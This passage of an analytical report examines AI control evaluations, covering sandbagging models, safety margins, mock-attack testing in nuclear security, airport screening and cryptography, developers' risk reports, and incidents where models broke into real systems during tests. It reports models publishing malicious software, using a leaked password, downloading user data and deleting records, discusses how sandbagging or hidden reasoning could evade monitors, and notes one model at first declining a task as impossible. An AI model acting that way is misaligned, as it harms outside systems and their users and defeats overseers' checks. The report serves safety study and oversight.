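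In a control evaluation, the testers tell the agent to play the attacker, so the test isn't hidden from it. They want to measure what the agent can do, so its awareness of the test can distort the result only if it leads the agent to underperform. An honest agent may be reluctant to attack, but only a scheming one has a strategic reason to underperform. Believing that a situation is artificial might even make some models attack more freely, as may have happened in the Mythos 5 incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated.

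The company can also rely less on the agent's effort by using human attackers, a different model or a specially trained copy. Alignment tests have no such substitute, because only the agent itself can show how it chooses to behave.

Balesni and colleagues suggest two other checks on underperformance. One is to monitor the agent's reasoning for an intention to sandbag, which works only if the agent can't hide that reasoning. UK AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The other check is to test a series of models at regular steps of general ability and investigate any stronger model that suddenly falls below the trend. But a model that held back just enough to stay on the trend wouldn't stand out,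 and the blue team in the auditing game found nothing suspicious in Cedar's imitation of a weaker model.

### From a measured gap to a safety margin

If testers can estimate how much ability they usually miss, they can add a *safety margin* to the red team's result. Past improvements in elicitation offer some guidance on how much testers miss because of poor instructions and missing tools, and Balesni and colleagues suggest extrapolating from them. For example, a developer could retest last year's model with this year's methods to see how much ability the original test missed.

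For sandbagging, the engineering company could hide a known attacking ability in copies of its agent and give them to testers who don't have the password. Suppose the copies succeed in 50% of attempts with the password, and the testers get them to 40% without it. The company now wants to correct the red team's success rate of 2%, and the answer depends on how it expresses the gap:

| How the company expresses the gap | Margin | Corrected success rate |
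|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Add 10 points | 12% |
| Ratio of success rates | Multiply by 1.25 | 2.5% |
| Ratio of odds | Multiply the odds by 1.5 | 3.0% |

One experiment can't show which correction is right. The company would do better to measure the gap on attacks about as difficult as the real ones, so that the three methods give similar answers. If the red team never succeeded, multiplying its success rate by any margin still gives zero. The company would then have to apply the margin to the upper limit on that rate, such as the 1% that follows from 300 independent failures.

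Small gaps can also compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and at each step the testers draw out 90% of the success rate the agent could achieve. Over the whole attack they draw out 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the achievable rate. The red team's rate is then too low by a factor of nearly three, although the factor at each step is only 1.11.

Basing a margin on the average gap is risky, because the company has only one agent and its abilities may be harder to elicit than most models'. The largest gap the testers found is a more cautious choice. If they measured the gap on each of *n* locked models, the chance that another model of the same kind has a larger gap than all of them is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 models, this bound is 5%. UK AISI's auditing games, including a practice round, had four sandbagging models, which would give a bound of 20%.

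That calculation applies only to another model of the same kind, and a real schemer may be different. Researchers usually hide an ability with a short course of narrow training, so it isn't surprising that another short course can bring it back. A model that came to sandbag during its main training, in pursuit of its own goals, might have no separate rule that a few examples could remove. It might also respond to the testers' methods, which a password-locked model doesn't do. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a real sandbagger could also be easier to catch, if it has to reason about its strategy where a monitor can read that reasoning.

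The size of the gap also depends on how well the researchers hid the ability. The same elicitation methods recover nearly everything from a simple password-locked model and much less from one like Finke and colleagues', so a company could get a small margin or a very large one depending on which test models it chose. It could at least hide the ability in several ways, from easy to hard to recover, and publish the share recovered from each. If that share fell steeply as the locks became harder to break, a margin based on easy locks would give little assurance about a model that nobody had locked on purpose.

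## Mock attackers in nuclear security, aviation and cryptography

Several fields used staged attacks long before anyone tried them on AI models. American nuclear plants have faced mock terrorists since 1991, undercover investigators carry imitation bombs through airport checkpoints, and cryptographers publish new designs so other experts can try to break them. The engineering company can learn from these fields what can go wrong when people treat failed mock attacks as evidence of safety.

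### An attacker defined in advance

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, tests plant security with *force-on-force* exercises. A mock attacking force tries to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it that a real attack would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use guns fitted with lasers, and sensors record the hits. A separate group of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

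The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides beforehand what kind of attacker a plant has to withstand. This *design basis threat* specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and the details are secret. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the definition does not cover the largest possible attack. Plants don't have to defend against attacks from the air, for example, or against a foreign government. The exemption for foreign governments dates from 1967, when officials were thinking of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

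A pass is therefore conditional on the definition. The overall risk has two parts:

P(attack succeeds) = P(within definition) × P(succeeds, if within) + P(beyond definition) × P(succeeds, if beyond)

Suppose one real attack in five is beyond the definition, and that 6% of attacks within it and 80% of attacks beyond it would succeed. Then 21% of all attacks would succeed, but the exercises can measure only the 6% rate.

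GAO also criticised how the NRC revised the definition in 2003. The NRC's threat analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after the nuclear industry objected, partly over the cost of defending against them. The commissioners then removed two weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed the draft after studying the intelligence further, not because of the objections. GAO answered that the intelligence had not changed. It asked the commissioners for explicit criteria, but NRC officials resisted because detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

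A regulator can reasonably ask what a private guard force can stop. But if the regulator uses the answer to help define the attacker, the exercises partly test plants against attacks that the guards were already judged able to stop.

### Defenders who knew the date

Between 1991 and 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out 80 evaluations of security at nuclear plants, each with several mock attacks. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), the attackers won at least one exercise in 29 of the evaluations, or 36%. Plants had up to 12 months' notice, and in at least 45 cases they used it to add guards, barriers or training. The attackers won at least one exercise in 22% of those cases, compared with 54% of the other 35, in which plants apparently relied on their normal security. Plants that had added security could return to their old arrangements after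 the evaluation.

Some of that difference may be because better-run plants also prepared more. But the true failure rate of everyday security may have been higher than 54%. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plant's security plan called for, 80% more on average, although the reports recorded extra guards in only 11 cases. If the official was right, at least seven of the 35 apparently ordinary plants also had extra guards.

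The attackers were weak as well. They were off-duty guards, guards from other companies and plant managers, and some had an interest in losing. None were trained in terrorist tactics, and they usually carried rubber guns. The NRC never tested the full design basis threat because, the official in charge told GAO, the attackers would have won so often that the programme might not have survived. The Department of Energy used a trained attacking force at its own nuclear sites, often tested against threats greater than its official one, and required sites to keep any reinforcements they made for the test.

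The NRC (2003) replied that GAO's report was mostly about the past, and that its key issues were "relatively minor" and nearly corrected. In a letter to a member of Congress, the NRC had also argued that the exercises "were not pass-fail exams" but a way to find weaknesses. This is a fair defence of the exercises as training, since even amateur attackers can reveal a badly placed guard post. But an agency that defends its tests this way can't also use the pass rate as a bound on what real attackers would achieve.

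The NRC improved the exercises by testing each site every three years instead of every eight, cutting the notice to 8–12 weeks, introducing the lasers and using attackers with military training. GAO staff watched three of the new inspections. At one site, some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in every exercise, and they apparently reached their targets in two. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over six months, and the site passed a second inspection. GAO still saw information leak to the defenders. A site employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have told the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so they might never test the inner defences of a plant with strong outer ones.

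Results are now much better. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 lists 33 exercises. The guards succeeded in 30 and failed in two. In the other, the attackers destroyed part of what they needed to destroy, but not all of it. No year since 2018 had more than two failures. With two failures in 33 exercises, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 18%, and it should probably be higher because exercises at the same site are not independent.

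The improvement is probably real, since plants spent heavily on security after 2001 and the exercises became harder. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, agrees that plants perform much better. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he puts the current failure rate at 5–10% of plants a year, compared with 27 failures among the 57 plants tested by 1998. None of these figures covers attacks beyond the official definition.

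### Attackers who work for the industry

In 2004 the NRC considered hiring its mock attackers from a company that the nuclear industry had chosen. The same company supplied guards to about half of the sites, according to Wells's testimony for GAO (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2004). At those sites, its employees would have been attacking their colleagues, and a convincing win would have embarrassed their employer's customers.

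The industry still supplies the attackers. The NRC (2013) explained that they work to its specifications and that plants have to know the date so that they can arrange a second set of guards. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one of today's two teams, and two companies that own plants manage the other. According to an NRC background paper, inspectors and military special operations advisers oversee the teams to limit conflicts of interest, and the NRC writes the attack scenarios. A plant may challenge any part of a scenario that it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat, as the blue team in Balesni and colleagues' contest may object to an unfair attack.

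The plants will soon have more control over the exercises. In February 2026, the NRC's executive director recommended several changes (King (2026), in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). The plants could write their own detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval, and a scoring system that the industry was developing would cap how many features of the official threat a single exercise could use. The NRC would stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and it would no longer label exercises effective or ineffective. King acknowledged that people might see the changes as reducing the NRC's independence and the plants' accountability. The commissioners went further and decided that the NRC will stop running exercises after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, and will instead watch one that the plant conducts (Safford (2026), in *Staff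 Requirements*).

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, gave two reasons for the overhaul in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Groom said that plants' scenarios can be more realistic because plants know their own buildings better than the NRC does, and that both sides can concentrate on learning when there is no verdict. Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling.

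Groom is right that inside knowledge can make an attack stronger, and a red team at the engineering company should have it too. But inside knowledge helps only if the people who have it want the attack to succeed, and a plant that designs its own test has little reason to look for a scenario it would lose. According to the NRC's background paper, a plant's exercise that inspectors merely observe lacks the independent attackers, standard equipment and NRC-written scenarios. Dropping the verdict may make the discussion afterwards more honest, but it also leaves outsiders without a failure rate they could use to judge the plants.

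By Lyman's account, the industry responded to the failed tests of the 1990s by pushing the NRC to cancel the exercises, and the NRC did so in the summer of 1998. It reversed the decision only after members of its staff objected and the dispute reached the newspapers. The official who avoided testing the full threat was also trying to protect the programme. Even an honest tester may choose a weaker attack for fear that a strong one will end the testing. Paying red-team members for the flaws they find, as Balesni and colleagues propose, would improve individual incentives but wouldn't stop an employer from cancelling the red team.

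### Airport checkpoints

In the best-known tests of American airport screening, the testers were independent of the agency they tested. Investigators from the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, citing officials briefed on the results. Government officials later confirmed the figure to CNN, whose story appears in CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. A department spokesperson cautioned that numbers in such reports never look good.

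Although the sample was small, the true miss rate for attacks like these was at least 89%, with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. That figure is also a lower bound on how often the best smugglers could succeed, even if the red team was less skilled than they are.

Routine records could not have shown the problem. Screeners can count only the weapons they find, so a checkpoint that seizes five a week might be finding five out of five or five out of a hundred. Seizures also come mostly from careless travellers, such as those who forget a knife in a bag and make no effort to hide it, whereas the investigators were imitating determined attackers. The engineering company's log of blocked actions would likewise omit leaks that nobody noticed.

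Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, noted that the Secretary of Homeland Security had reassigned the TSA's acting head. The Secretary also ordered a series of corrective actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests*. That September, Inspector General John Roth told a Senate committee about covert tests at eight airports, whereas Fishel and colleagues had written of dozens. The aviation site 50SKYSHADES quotes Roth as blaming technology and procedures as well as human error, so retraining the screeners would have fixed only part of the problem.

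Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared the airport result with the NRC's figures for 2014, when guards failed in one exercise out of 23, and added that the testing methods differ. They differ so much that the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at the job. Nuclear guards prepared for an announced attack by a team their own industry had hired, while airport screeners faced undercover investigators among ordinary passengers.

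### HAWK and the limits of expert review

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a design is secure. They publish it, invite experts to attack it, and trust it more the longer the attacks fail. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new *digital signature* schemes that would withstand future quantum computers. A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes one candidate, HAWK, from an international team that included researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch research centre CWI. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third. Many saw it as a successor to Falcon, a scheme NIST had already chosen to standardise, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

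Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy considered the key idea and rejected it too soon, but another worked out how to use it.

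One Anthropic researcher worked with the model. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive.

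Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on July 28. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers had helped verify it. HAWK stopped being a NIST candidate the day after publication, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. Nobody had yet deployed the scheme.

For two years, experts estimated HAWK's security from the best attack they knew, until Mythos Preview showed that the estimate was far too high. If HAWK's reviewers had been a red team and Mythos Preview the agent under test, the assumption of red-team competitiveness would have been false. The reviewers were specialists who knew that such a symmetry would be dangerous, so poor preparation doesn't explain why they missed it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software, two years without a failure justified only an even chance of another two, assuming the same kind of attackers.

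The case has limits as evidence. The reviewers had other schemes to examine, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK, so the model may have outdone them partly by putting more work into it. Anthropic also chose to publish its strongest results, so the case is not evidence of how often a model will beat expert review. Human experts have overturned such estimates too, showing that SIKE, another NIST candidate, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. AES, the standard cipher that NIST adopted in 2001, has fared better. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a shortened version 200 to 800 times faster but did not break the full cipher.

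The AES work also shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything. At first the model made no serious attempt at the problem and replied that nobody could improve on existing attacks. The researcher wrote back that models tend to think the task is impossible and so don't try. After a few such messages, the model found the new attack within days. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed attack and taken it as evidence of the cipher's strength. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to check the result, much longer than the model took to find it.

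Defences for AI models have had similar problems. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger attacks beat 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

### How the fields differ

| | Nuclear plants | Airport checkpoints | Cryptography |
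|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the attacker | The NRC, after hearing the industry | Investigators outside the TSA | Nobody; any method counts |
| Who pays the testers | The industry pays the mock attackers | The government | The reviewers' own employers |
| Do real attacks check the estimate? | Hardly ever | Rarely, since successful smuggling leaves no record | A published attack is itself a real one |
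| Can the defence be repaired? | Yes, at a cost | Yes, with new equipment, procedures and training | Easily before deployment, slowly afterwards |

Of the three fields, cryptography has the most demanding tests. Reviewers attack the actual design, without the simulated weapons or agreed starting time of a nuclear security exercise, so any attack that breaks the signature scheme HAWK in a test would also break it in use. Anyone can take part, so no single employer can weaken the attack. The main remaining source of error is that a better attacker may come along. Nuclear exercises share this weakness, and their attackers, setting and defenders' readiness may also be unrealistic.

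A control evaluation resembles cryptography in that the engineering company's red team can attack the real safeguards thousands of times. It also resembles nuclear security, because the company pays the red team's salaries and decides what the team may know, which tools it gets and when it stops. Publishing the safeguards would let outsiders attack them too, but would also reveal them to the agent.

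The NRC enlarged its design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a nuclear plant must defend against, only because real attacks had gone beyond it. In February 1993 an intruder drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant, crashed into the turbine building and stayed free for four hours. The World Trade Center was bombed later that month, and the NRC then added vehicle bombs to the threat. It enlarged the threat again after September 11, 2001. A company that waits for real misconduct to correct its assumptions about a scheming agent would also learn only after the fact, and only if somebody noticed the misconduct.

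Repair works best when a mock attack exposes a weakness before a real one does. The nuclear plant spent its $37 million after losing an exercise, not a real attack, and HAWK dropped out of NIST's selection before anybody relied on it. The engineering company could likewise strengthen its monitor after a red team beat it, before any source code leaked. Strengthening the monitor after a real leak would not get the code back.

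## How developers' risk reports combine the evidence, and how they fared

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published several reports on the risk that its models would act against its wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. They are the fullest public attempts to combine alignment evidence and control measures in a safety argument about real models. In the summer of 2026, the company discovered that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models do not seem to have been scheming, but the break-ins tested several of the reports' assumptions.

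### The reports before the break-ins

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and moderately confident that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They didn't think these two judgments were enough, so they also went through the main ways a model could do damage.

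The judgements about a model's ability and its goals can easily be wrong together. A model that could hide complex sabotage could probably also hide its goals from the tests, so underestimating its ability would undermine the evidence about its goals.

Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to August 20 of that year, when the company sent the main draft to reviewers. Its later edits clarified the situation as of that date and did not add safeguards. This is a strength because safeguards added for a review can be removed afterwards. American nuclear plants, for example, used to add guards before an announced exercise and could send them home once it was over.

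In February 2026, Anthropic opened its case for Claude Opus 4.6 with three claims:

- Earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model in research all gave reason to expect good behaviour.
- The company's alignment tests had found no coherent dangerous goals.
- The model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

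Anthropic used its claim about the model's ability to undermine the tests to support its alignment evidence. If Opus 4.6 was more capable than the company thought, the clean test results would be much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first to cover the whole company, began its argument about sabotage in the same way.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic looked at how well the model could reason without revealing its thoughts, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It also checked the tasks and data used in training, and red-teamed its monitoring of reinforcement learning. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

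The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model yet and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because the risk is the probability of scheming multiplied by the probability of harm given scheming. For example, if the first falls from 2% to 1% between two models while the second rises from 1% to 5% because the newer model is more capable, the risk rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. Better alignment evidence can lower the total risk only if it improves faster than the model's ability to do damage.

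Redwood Research notes that the April case depends on the reliability of the alignment assessment, since Anthropic argued that it would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. But even a reliable assessment describes the model only at the time of testing. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely benign motives could develop dangerous ones during deployment, which could then become widespread. Its author considers this the most plausible route to consistently hostile models in the near future, and thinks Anthropic's report on Mythos dealt with the problem reasonably well while other risk reports didn't. If the author is right, good test results from before release would gradually become less informative, and the developer would have to rely more on control measures.

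### The August 2026 formula

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the argument into a formula. The report mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. If Model 2 had been misaligned, it would therefore have had many chances to do damage inside the company.

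Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or the decisions of major governments.

*Misalignment* is a wider category than scheming here, because it includes bad behaviour that a model makes no attempt to hide. Anthropic distinguished kinds it had already seen from unknown kinds. It called misalignment *pervasive* if it appears across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in particular ones. In words, the formula is

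expected harm = sum over kinds of misalignment of (chance that it is present × harm it would do × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent)

Most of the eight claims in the report give a rough size for one of these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it is present | Harm it would do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |
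| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers both factors: expected harm is low | See left | Likely to prevent catastrophe (Claim 5) |

Two further terms cover what the table leaves out. In Claim 7, Anthropic argued that its eight pathways were sufficient, mainly because it had thought carefully and found no others that mattered. In Claim 8, it argued that people were unlikely to deliberately build misalignment into a model, because this would be hard to do unnoticed and few would have a motive.

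The formula doesn't assume independence, because each factor applies only to cases where that kind of misalignment is present. Independence matters when Anthropic argues for the size of a factor. For Claim 3, it offered four arguments that unknown severe pervasive misalignment was improbable. It rated such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour supported a rating of "somewhat unlikely", as did a review of how the company had trained these models. Anthropic combined the four arguments to conclude that such misalignment was "very unlikely".

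That step is reasonable only if the four arguments don't all fail for the same reason. They do have different weaknesses. For example, models trained to be pervasively misaligned in the experiments weren't subtle about it, which is some evidence of how such models behave even if the ordinary alignment tests are poor. Anthropic had become less sure of this argument after a summer incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on Anthropic being able to notice misalignment, in the earlier models and the current ones respectively.

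### One claim that supports the others

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to judge and restrain them. The formula has no separate term for this claim, but it allows Anthropic to treat a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that the models are not misaligned.

Claim 2 relies on Claim 1 because Anthropic judged known misalignment to be mild partly on the grounds that it had seen no covert misbehaviour. Claims 3 and 4 rely on it because both rest on inferring what a model is like from what testers observed. Claim 5 also relies on it, since safeguards that work by detection won't stop a model that can avoid detection. If Claim 1 is false, misalignment is more likely and safeguards protect less, so strong covert ability is a common-cause failure for most of the argument.

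Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 0.5% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, which gives a risk of 0.1%. If Claim 1 is false, the figures are 5% and 80%, which gives a risk of 4%. A company that is 95% sure of Claim 1 should put its overall risk at about 0.3%, three times as high as if it assumed the claim was true. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false, and more alignment tests of the usual kind would do little to reduce that part.

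Anthropic listed this weakness first among four limitations of its analysis. The other three were that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These limitations overlap, because a sudden jump in ability could give a model strong covert capabilities, and evaluation awareness would help it use them.

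Some direct evidence supports Claim 1. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left plenty of traces in models' written reasoning and in computer logs, and concludes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later.

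But a list of known incidents would omit any that left no trace, just as records of airport seizures omit whatever screeners missed. The evidence therefore shows that some models conceal their misbehaviour badly, but not that all of them do. Rein also warns that records help only if the agent can't tamper with them, and wants companies to treat the systems that record and display an agent's work as critical to security.

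### What the safeguards can do

The August report's most detailed argument about control measures concerns models that Anthropic uses internally and harm that it could reverse. The argument's four steps are that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that it could then limit the damage.

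The third step depends on how the monitor's misses are related. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the model makes 20 attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. If instead the monitor has a 20% chance of recognising the model's whole approach and otherwise misses every attempt, the chance of catching anything stays at 20%, however often the model tries. The argument also provides little assurance about a model that makes a single well-chosen attempt.

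Anthropic treated harder cases separately. One is sandbagging spread thinly across a lot of safety research, where a monitor may have no single harmful act to find. Anthropic argued that this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own and that staff might still notice it. Another is irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company, which may be detected too late. For use outside the company, Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to help, and relied more on its expectation that outside use poses less risk than internal use.

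Its weakest claim about safeguards is that if misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, catastrophe is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means a 60% chance, the safeguards reduce the risk by a factor of 2.5. To get the risk below 0.1%, Anthropic would then need alignment evidence that the chance of such misalignment is below 0.25%, assuming the misalignment would cause a catastrophe without the safeguards.

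This is close to the case that a control evaluation should cover, but Anthropic relied mainly on the claim that no model was hostile. It may have been right to do so, since a weak claim about safeguards is better than an inflated one. But a reader who doubts the alignment evidence can't get similar assurance from the control measures. Anthropic also often uses Claude models to review what other Claude models have done, so a pervasive fault might affect both the safeguards and the models they check.

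### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports since the pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions and agreed that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, but thin where it was used to put a limit on the model's abilities. METR also objected to Anthropic describing one score as an "approximate upper bound", because further training could have raised it.

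These objections are serious because Anthropic had used the model's limited ability to defend its alignment evidence. An elicitation gap in the ability tests would have weakened both the claim of limited ability and the alignment evidence.

METR reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to publish changes resembling the second. Outside review can therefore improve a safety case as well as assess it. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different part of Anthropic's February report, finding that the section on the danger of models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion.

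*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August formula and its claims. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the outcome by saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

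A reviewer who sees only the developer's document can find gaps in the reasoning but usually can't discover missing facts. If Anthropic didn't know about an incident, such a reviewer wouldn't either, so their agreement would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had said they hadn't. The review concerns a different danger, but it suggests what reviewers can add when they don't have to take the developer's evidence as given.

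### A person in the model's place

METR also tested some of Anthropic's control measures directly. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company in the first half of 2026, acting as a misbehaving model might, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort.

A strong attacker had beaten the safeguards, so if the engineering company got this result from its own red team, it could no longer use the red team's success rate as a reassuring bound. METR nevertheless inferred that current models would find it very hard to beat the safeguards, because the researcher had been able to plan in private, while models do much of their planning in written reasoning that monitors can read. METR wrote that monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

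The inference is sensible, but it changes what the safety argument depends on. Once the red team has succeeded, it no longer helps to show that the red team is competitive with the model. The argument now requires the model to be clearly worse than the red team, in a way that makes it easy to catch. A model could be a better programmer than the researcher and still be easy to catch if it can't plan an attack without writing the plan down.

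That protects people only if the model plans in text, monitors read the text, and they draw the right conclusion from it. UK AISI's December findings on monitoring suggest that the first condition is becoming less secure. An argument from a model's inability has to be remade for every new model, and it doesn't show how close the current model is to having the missing ability. A bound from a failed attack also stops holding as models improve, but a developer can at least strengthen the red team.

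METR's result also came from only one person's attempt, so it can't give a reliable success rate. But one success was enough to show that the monitors had gaps a capable attacker could find.

### The break-ins

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its own evaluations. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it announced three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

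All of them happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a secret piece of information in a fictional company's computer systems. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public products.

When Anthropic later assessed the incidents, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. During an exercise of nearly 1,900 actions, the model published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to get into a real database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

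Anthropic's researchers then tried to find out whether the model had good reason to think so. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 what the model had seen, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

They also restarted the run from shortly before the model committed to the plan, and added signs that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns. When they told the model outright, in a line of text, that the system was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the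 same thing.

The other incidents were less troubling in some respects. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the company in four runs, downloading users' data and deleting records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped attacking once it realised its mistake. That may have been luck, since the model went on attacking most of the time when the researchers reran the transcript.

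In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. It later withdrew this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incidents both to failed operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

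### What the first search missed

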